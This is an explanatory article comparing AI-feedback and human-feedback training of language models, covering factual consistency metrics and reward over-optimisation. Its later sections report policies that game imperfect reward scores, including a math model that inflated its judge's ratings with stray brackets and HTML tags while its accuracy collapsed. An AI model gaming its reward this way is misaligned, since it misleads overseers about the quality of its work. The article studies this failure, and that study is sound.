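# Factual inconsistency and loss of coherence in language models trained on AI feedback, and methods of grounding their text

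## How models are trained on AI feedback, and what factual consistency and coherence mean

Large language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. They acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, on a very large body of text. Later stages shape how they answer. In one, developers collect judgments about which answers are better and adjust the model to make such answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the judgments, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when they come from another language model or the model being trained.

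AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that an AI judgment on a pair of summaries cost about $0.06, compared with about $0.67 for a human one. However, some researchers have reported that training on AI feedback makes a model's text less faithful to its source, or repetitive and disjointed. Others found no loss, or found the fault in the model trained on human feedback instead. To compare these reports, we need to know where in training an error can be rewarded and which quality of the text each experiment measured.

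### From two answers to a label

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method but used it only for harmlessness. A language model chose the less harmful of two answers in 182,831 comparisons, while people supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues later ran the whole process on AI verdicts alone, and their summarisation experiment is a convenient example.

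Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. Lee and colleagues used Reddit posts paired with summaries. The model being trained, called the policy, was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. The next step requires pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the standard method, the fine-tuned model writes both answers, but Lee and colleagues reused an existing collection of about 92,000 summary pairs.

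A second language model, the judge, then compares the two. In this case it was the largest PaLM 2. Its prompt contains instructions, the post, both summaries and the closing words "Preferred Summary=". The researchers do not need the judge to finish that line. They read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", and convert them with a softmax:

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad q_2 = 1 - q_1.$$

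The result is a soft label such as [0.6, 0.4], which keeps the judge's uncertainty, whereas a hard label records only the winner. *Constitutional AI* reports much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. Lee and colleagues also had the judge first write out its reasoning about the two summaries, then added that text to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries, the large judge chose the same position both times in 18% of cases and the smallest in 56%. They therefore queried the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when B comes first, the averaged label for A is 0.6. Averaging cancels a constant bias towards one position, but not a bias towards a feature of the text,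 such as length, because the feature moves with the summary.

### The reward model and the KL penalty

Asking a large judge about every answer during training would be slow, so the usual next step is to fit a reward model, a smaller language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

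$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training picks the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

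$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over the dataset $D$ of compared pairs, $r_w$ is the score that the reward model gives to the preferred answer $y_w$, and $r_l$ is its score for the rejected answer $y_l$. With soft labels the loss becomes a cross-entropy, and a label of 0.6 pulls the two scores towards a gap of about 0.4 instead of pushing them ever further apart.

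Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt matters. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so no particular score means that an answer is true or good enough. If both summaries in a pair contain an invented fact, one of them is still preferred.

In the reinforcement-learning phase the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the policy to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty:

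$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The formula uses only the prompts from $D$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the fine-tuned model from which training started. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much this divergence reduces the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer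 ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.23 points of reward.

The KL penalty is used because the reward model was trained on text like the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable as the policy's text moves away from that. Lee and colleagues used a slight variant, weighting the reward by $1-\beta$ and the penalty by $\beta$, with $\beta = 0.05$. Too weak a penalty can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. The penalty does not guard against factual errors, because it keeps the policy close to the starting model, including the errors that model already made.

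The reward is also coarse. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the model receives it once, after the last token. A summary with nine accurate statements and one invented one gets a single score, which doesn't identify the invented statement.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

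$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. So it cancels. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when the policy has made answer $y$ likelier than it was under the reference model. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

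$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is strongest for pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

DPO works the same way whether a person or a model chose the preferred answers. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) sampled two answers per question from Llama 3-8B, a small open model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the less harmful one. About 5,000 of these pairs were then used for DPO. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so any mistake in GPT-4o's choices goes directly into the training signal.

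### Judges that score directly, and models that judge themselves

A reward model has a further drawback. It learned from answers by the initial policy, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like that material. Lee and colleagues call this staleness, and their way round it, direct-RLAIF, drops the reward model and asks the judge to rate each new answer from 1 to 10 while training runs. They take the probability $P(i\mid y,x)$ that the judge assigns to each score token $i$, normalise these to sum to one, and compute

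$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x),$$

which they then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 thus gives 7.5 before rescaling. The wording of the prompt matters more here than it might seem. For pairwise comparison, the detailed instructions define accuracy and ask the judge to weigh it. The direct-scoring prompt for summaries asks only for "quality", with 1 as awful and 10 as perfect, and leaves the judge to decide how much an invented detail should cost.

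The model being trained can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score each from 0 to 5, averaging three scoring attempts. They used the best and worst answers as a DPO pair and discarded ties. The improved model then produced and judged the data for the next round, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. The scoring prompt awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not explicitly for factual accuracy, though "expert knowledge" may imply it. The prompt also instructs the model to draw on web search, although Yuan and colleagues note that the model could not search the web.

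Self-judging has since been used in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes dropping single-score reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy grades answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to write. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model grades each rubric item in a separate call, with an instruction to ignore every other quality, and the reward is the mean of the yes-or-no verdicts. A false statement therefore lowers the reward only if it makes the answer fail a rubric item.

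### Four qualities that are easy to confuse

Everyday talk of a "bad" summary runs together at least four things. Factual consistency is agreement with a given source. Factual accuracy is agreement with the facts of the world. Coherence is how well the sentences connect and stay on the point, and fluency is the quality of the single sentences. An invented source text helps to separate them:

> The museum in Harwick reopens on Saturday. A leak had closed it in March. Its new exhibit is a model of Apollo 11, the mission that put the first people on the Moon in 1968. Children enter free.

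The landing was in 1969, so the source contains one error. Take everything it states about the museum as true.

| Summary | Fails only in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Harwick museum reopens on Saturday with a model of Apollo 11, the mission that Neil Armstrong commanded. | Factual consistency | Armstrong did command it, but the source does not mention him. |
| The Harwick museum reopens on Saturday with a model of Apollo 11, which put the first people on the Moon in 1968. | Factual accuracy | The date matches the source and is wrong. |
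| Children enter free. Apollo 11 put the first people on the Moon. A leak closed the museum in Harwick in March. | Coherence | Each sentence is sound, but nothing connects the Moon to the museum. |
| The Harwick museum reopen on Saturday after leak, and new exhibit there show model of Apollo 11. | Fluency | The content is right and in order; the grammar is not. |

From here on, "hallucination" means a statement presented as fact that is false or that the source does not support. The Armstrong summary and the 1968 summary each contain one, for opposite reasons.

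Published experiments do not always define these terms in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' judge prompt, a summary is "accurate" if it adds nothing to the post and does not mislead, which is the same as factual consistency. Their definition of "coherence" includes being free of English errors, which is part of fluency. A coherence result obtained with this prompt could therefore reflect bad grammar as much as disconnected sentences.

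### How researchers measure them

The most direct method is to ask people. Lee and colleagues showed three evaluators per case a post with several summaries and asked them to rank the summaries from best to worst, without ties. They used the rankings to compute win rates, the share of cases in which raters placed one policy's summary above another's. A win rate measures overall preference, so a summary can win on coverage or polish while containing an invented detail. Researchers interested in one quality have to ask about it separately.

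An automatic alternative for judging factual consistency is an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Given the Harwick text and a summary, a good one would assign a low score to the sentence about Armstrong and a high score to the wrong date, because the date follows from the source. The model therefore measures consistency with the source, rather than accuracy or coherence.

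Longer answers need a finer unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information, which makes a verdict per sentence too crude. They split each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its factual precision is

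$$P = \frac{S}{T}.$$

An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75. Human checkers found that ChatGPT's biographies had an average precision of 58%, excluding refusals. The checking cost $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages and uses a language model to judge whether they support each claim.

Two later measures, SAFE and VeriScore, extend the idea beyond biographies by checking claims against Google Search. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that SAFE still extracts opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number", and limited their own measure to verifiable claims about a single event or state. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main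 metric, with GPT-5 doing the checking.

A claim that these measures label "unsupported" may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest, which VeriScore also counts as unsupported.

Precision has a more basic problem, which is that the easiest way to raise it is to write less. An answer consisting of one safe claim has a precision of 1. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a recall term, $R = \min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean $2PR/(P+R)$, or zero if no claim has support. With $K = 25$:

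| Answer | Claims $T$ | Supported $S$ | Precision | Recall | F1@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Long | 40 | 25 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The single sentence has the highest precision but the lowest F1. The long answer has the highest F1, even though it contains 15 unsupported claims and the medium answer contains only 5. Which of these two is better depends on how much a wrong statement harms the reader, but the F1 formula ranks them without taking that into account.

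Real comparisons show the same reversal. In one test in *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the highest precision, 92.8, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the model with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer and had the lowest F1.

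Recall in this sense only counts true statements, though, regardless of their importance. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she became queen after being excluded from the succession. Adding a few more true statements about her childhood would raise its recall just as well as adding that explanation.

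## What a direct comparison of AI and human feedback found

Lee and colleagues compared two policies that differed mainly in whether people or the large PaLM 2 judge had labelled the training pairs. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned PaLM 2 model and trained on the same Reddit posts, with reward models fitted to the same pairs of summaries. The human labels came from comparisons made for an earlier OpenAI project. However, the two reward models started from different checkpoints, each chosen because it worked better with that kind of label. The researchers repeated the comparison on helpful and harmless dialogue, using conversations collected by Anthropic.

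### Win rates and harmless rates

The table gives the win rates from human raters for summaries and helpful answers, before and after an adjustment for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

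The unadjusted gaps between AI and human feedback are not statistically significant. Raters preferred each policy's summaries to the dataset's human-written reference summaries about 80% of the time.

The adjustment matters because both trained policies wrote more. Their summaries averaged 164 characters with AI feedback and 161 with human feedback, against 132 for the SFT model. To estimate what would happen at equal length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the length ratio $\rho$ of the two summaries:

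$$P(\text{first summary preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\rho).$$

The adjusted win rate is the regression's prediction at $\rho = 1$. The adjustment removes more than half of each policy's lead over SFT on summaries, but the two policies remain about level with each other. This correction is rough because a longer summary may deserve to win for covering more of the post, and the regression can't separate that from a preference for length itself.

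For harmless dialogue, the raters judged each answer separately because many pairs were equally safe. They rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the one trained with human feedback, and 64% from the one trained with SFT alone. This was the only task on which AI feedback clearly did better than human feedback. The result has little bearing on factual accuracy, since an answer can be harmless but wrong, or harmless because it contains almost no information.

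Lee and colleagues tested direct scoring on summaries with a much smaller judge, an instruction-tuned model the same size as the policy. Direct scoring beat SFT in 74% of cases. Training with a reward model built from the same judge's pairwise labels beat SFT in 68%, and raters preferred direct scoring to this method 60% of the time. After adjusting for length, the three figures fall to 65%, 59% and 56%. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring does better because the reward model loses some of the judge's information.

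Training one reward model on human and AI labels together worked no better than training it on human labels alone. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy meaningfully improved on SFT once length was taken into account.

### Invented details and run-on sentences

The win rates don't show how the summaries differed, so Lee and colleagues also read some of them. Many were similar, but the researchers noticed two patterns.

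In some cases the human-feedback policy invented a detail where the AI-feedback policy did not. One post described a person with anxiety whose parents would not let them use the family's medical insurance. The human-feedback summary gave the author's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. In another example, the human-feedback summary ended with the author calling themselves lazy, in cruder words, but the AI-feedback summary left this out.

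The second pattern was that AI feedback sometimes produced less coherent or grammatical summaries than human feedback did. One AI-feedback summary began "Boyfriend is overly flirtatious with other girls, I've talked to him about it" and ran on into a third clause. Another began "Broke up with girl 1, she started dating my best friend". Run-on sentences like these are more a fault of fluency than of coherence in the strict sense. Human-feedback summaries had faults too, and one printed as the better of a pair breaks off at "I'm not sure".

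The AI-feedback summaries also contained factual slips. Lee and colleagues illustrate the quality of the two trained policies with summaries of a post by someone who bought a used computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr. The AI-feedback summary gives the price of "a used gaming-PC" as 7,000 kr, which is wrong unless the monitor counts as part of the PC. Lee and colleagues highlight this figure as a salient detail that the SFT summary missed.

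The 2023 version of the paper left open whether the two patterns held at scale. The 2024 version adds a blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, in which the policies did not differ significantly. This is evidence against a large gap, but the sample is small. If we count each example as a win or a loss, one policy would have had to win 44 of them (63%) for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If one policy invented a detail in 10% of summaries and the other in 5%, we would expect about seven cases against three or four, a difference that could easily be chance.

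### How the hallucination finding was reversed

Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), a blog post by a company that makes data-labelling software, reverses the first pattern, saying that the AI-feedback policy hallucinates where the human-feedback policy does not. The mistake comes from the 2023 version of Lee and colleagues' paper, which states that in some cases "RLAIF hallucinates when RLHF does not". But the paper's next sentence describes the hallucinations "in RLHF summaries", the example of the 20-year-old author comes from the human-feedback policy, and the caption of the table of examples also attributes the hallucinations to that policy, so the two names were swapped by mistake. The 2024 version corrects this.

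Argilla's post repeats the swapped sentence without "in some cases". It also mentions the invented age but attributes it only to "a summary", so readers cannot notice the contradiction. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes both patterns correctly. No version of the experiment supports the claim that AI feedback produced more hallucinations than human feedback.

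Later papers have also reported the main result inaccurately, in this case in favour of AI feedback. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the win rate on summaries over a policy trained on human feedback as 53%, but the original paper reports 50%. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes the models trained on AI feedback as "more preferred", which is true of harmlessness but not of summaries or helpfulness.

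### How closely the judge matched people

Lee and colleagues found that the large judge, with its best prompt, agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. Two people labelling the same dataset agree on an estimated 73–77% of all pairs. Confident cases are presumably easier, so comparing the two figures overstates how well the judge does relative to a person.

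Agreement also depended on the task and on the judge's size. With the best prompts, agreement was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. On summaries, the middle-sized judge agreed with people 73.8% of the time and the smallest 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the experiment as showing disagreement of "up to" 22%, but that is the figure for the largest judge with its best prompt. The smallest judge disagreed with people 37% of the time.

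How much this agreement matters for the finished policy is less clear. Replacing the large judge with the smallest one cut agreement by 15 points, but the win rate over SFT fell only from 71% to 68%, a difference that was not significant. In a separate test, a better prompt raised agreement by only two points, from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on the poorer prompt's labels matched held-out human preferences better, at 77.9% against 74.2%. The default recipe beat SFT in 71% of cases in the main comparison and 67% in the prompt test, so a gap of a few points between separate rating sessions means little.

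Agreement on which summary is better also doesn't show that the judge detects invented facts. Lee and colleagues give an example about adopted kittens with a parasite. The judge preferred a summary that named the parasite as Giardia, a detail they class as a hallucination, and it described that summary as accurate.

### Why equal win rates can hide unequal errors

Most of the evidence that the two kinds of feedback are equivalent comes from overall preference, and a simple calculation shows how weakly that tests factual consistency. Suppose that policy A invents a detail in a share $a$ of its summaries and policy B in a share $b$, independently of each other, and that the two are otherwise evenly matched. Suppose also that raters always notice an invented detail and always reject a summary that has one when the other does not. B's win rate over A is then

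$$W_B = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

If $a = 8\%$ and $b = 4\%$, A hallucinates twice as often as B, but B wins only 52% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% at the usual significance level would take about 2,400 independent comparisons, and Lee and colleagues had about 2,000 rated cases across all their experiments. Real raters will also miss some invented details, which brings B's win rate even closer to 50%.

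The raters may miss many factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people's overall preference scores under-represent factuality, and that an answer's assertiveness skews the rate of factual errors they perceive. This affects Lee and colleagues' comparison in two ways, because people supplied the labels for one of the policies and then evaluated both.

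Counting each kind of error separately can reveal changes that are not visible in a single preference score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) did this for question answering, using only human feedback. Ordinary preference training greatly reduced factual errors compared with supervised fine-tuning, but it increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. A third policy, trained with separate rewards for separate kinds of error, made fewer errors of both kinds than the preference-trained policy. When raters compared whole answers from these two policies, they rated the third policy better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a much narrower lead than the error counts would suggest. The experiment also shows that preference training can reduce coherence even without AI labels.

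### Later comparisons

A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled comparison of AI and human feedback that scores factual consistency or coherence separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from April 2026, still relies on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue.

*RLTHF* (2025) compares the two kinds of label again, using DPO and a newer judge, GPT-4o. On the Reddit summaries, training on human labels gave a win rate of 60.2% and training on GPT-4o's labels gave 59.2%, which fits the earlier result. The smaller GPT-4o mini reached 56.4%. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, human labels did better, with 55.7% against 49.2% for AI labels. The best results on both datasets came from AI labels with human corrections on the 6–7% of pairs selected for checking.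 But all of these are overall win rates, so they have the same weakness as the earlier ones.

There is one report of a loss in correctness. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that basic AI feedback made a model's answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. This result compares the model before and after AI feedback, so it doesn't show whether human labels would have had the same effect.

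## How over-optimisation makes text repetitive or broken

The run-on sentences in Lee and colleagues' AI-feedback summaries were small faults in text that still made sense. Optimising a policy harder against an imperfect score can cause much worse faults. The policy may add the same phrase to every answer, repeat its closing line over and over, or scatter stray symbols through its text, while its score keeps rising. Researchers first studied this kind of over-optimisation with rewards learned from human preferences, in work from 2020 and 2022. Similar failures have since appeared with AI feedback.

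### Why the score stops working

A reward model learns from pairs of fairly ordinary answers, in which many surface features correlate with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If the longer answer is better in every training pair, the reward model can learn that longer is always better, because no pair shows where extra length stops helping. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so its answers soon become longer than is useful.

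Random noise in the score wouldn't be enough to explain a fall in quality. Suppose the score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with score $s$, the expected true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, so quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the text becomes less like the training pairs. Gao and colleagues expect that this change accounts for most of the decline they measured.

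### A score that first helps and then hurts

Tracking the decline with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a model in their place. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which had itself learned from human preferences, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels, and a policy then trained against a proxy. The gold score counted as the truth. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

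$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The first is for reinforcement learning, and the second is for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both, $\alpha$ sets how much early movement helps and $\beta$ sets how quickly the benefit wears off. The starting model scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

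Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ as invented values. The proxy score rose roughly in line with $d$ in the experiments, so let it be $0.7d$:

| KL divergence | $d$ | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
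| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.14 |
| 49 | 7 | 4.9 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.0 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 10.5 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 14.0 | 0.02 |
| 625 | 25 | 17.5 | −1.09 |

True reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 55. At 400 the policy is hardly better than the starting model, and beyond that it is worse. Someone who saw only the proxy score would think training was going well throughout.

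Larger reward models and more labelled comparisons both reduced the damage from over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows in proportion to

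$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the divergence and 1.4 times the gain.

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, though $\log M$ explained nearly as much (99.0%). They only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, so $\log M$ can't be used directly as a KL limit in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve and to over-optimise.

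DPO has no separate reward model, but it shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

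OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, whose human comparisons Lee and colleagues later reused, published eight summaries from a policy optimised far beyond the peak against one of its reward models. All eight contain three question marks in a row, the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting" and a plea with "pls", and six contain "stubbornly". One describes a man who wants to learn gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. Although the summaries were no longer fluent, the researchers noted that they still gave the rough gist of each post.

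### Cases with AI feedback

*Constitutional AI* contains the earliest report of over-optimisation with AI labels. In response to harmful prompts, over-trained models became too harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. In one example, the user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model says no and condemns racism, then assures the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Each sentence is fluent, but the answer loses coherence because the reassurance has nothing to do with the question.

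The harmlessness labels in this experiment came from an AI, so they are the likely source of the phrase. But models trained on human harmlessness labels also used stock phrases. They often replied to sensitive questions with refusals such as "I can't answer that", and the researchers suspected this got worse as training went on.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short stories, using the model's own verdicts against a fixed rubric as the reward. Models trained this way repeated word sequences more often, and some of their stories contained tokens from other languages. The model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell to 73% of its initial value. A model with lower entropy chooses from fewer continuations, so the same wording comes up more often.

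Even so, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. An overall win rate can therefore improve while repetition gets worse, and it can also fail to reflect a change in factual errors.

Motwani and colleagues also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion improved steadily over 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when optimising for a learned human-preference score rather than a judge's verdicts.

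The most broken text comes from a test on school mathematics problems. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which was given the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. Without any restraint on the trained model, the judge's scores rose sharply, but real accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to raise its scores with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. Judges can also accept wrong answers that read well, and these errors are harder to notice.

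### Zhang's repeated closing lines

Zhang's replication of constitutional training with Llama 3-8B looks at first like another case of over-optimisation. The final model sometimes repeated its polite closing sentences again and again, thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Its scores on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, also fell:

| | Before constitutional training | After |
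|---|---|---|
| First turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

But Zhang traced the repetition to the supervised fine-tuning that came before any preference training. Llama had criticised and rewritten its own answers to harmful questions, and about 10,000 of the rewritten conversations became fine-tuning data. Many of the rewritten answers contained repeated emojis. Zhang believes the model overfitted to this pattern and began repeating whole sentences. If so, the repetition came from training on flawed AI-written examples, not from GPT-4o's preferences.

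The experiment doesn't show how much each stage contributed, because Zhang compares the final model with the one before both stages and gives no scores for the model in between. DPO may have made the repetition worse or only failed to remove it. The trained model also refused more requests, which may have lowered its scores. On a separate set of harmful prompts, the share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%.

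Zhang also argues that small models are more prone to this kind of collapse, since the 52-billion-parameter model in *Constitutional AI* did not have the problem. This is weak evidence, because the two projects also differed in their data, judges and training methods, and the larger model had stock phrases too.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit drift, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward score. Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the penalty. The penalty only made them settle sooner, much as early stopping would, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

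How much the penalty helps depends on how far the reward can be trusted. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics problems with two rewards: a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one and checked its format, and the language-model judge. The table gives test accuracy:

| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
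| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and had no benefit. The larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems when trained with the judge and no penalty, and adding the penalty prevented this loss.

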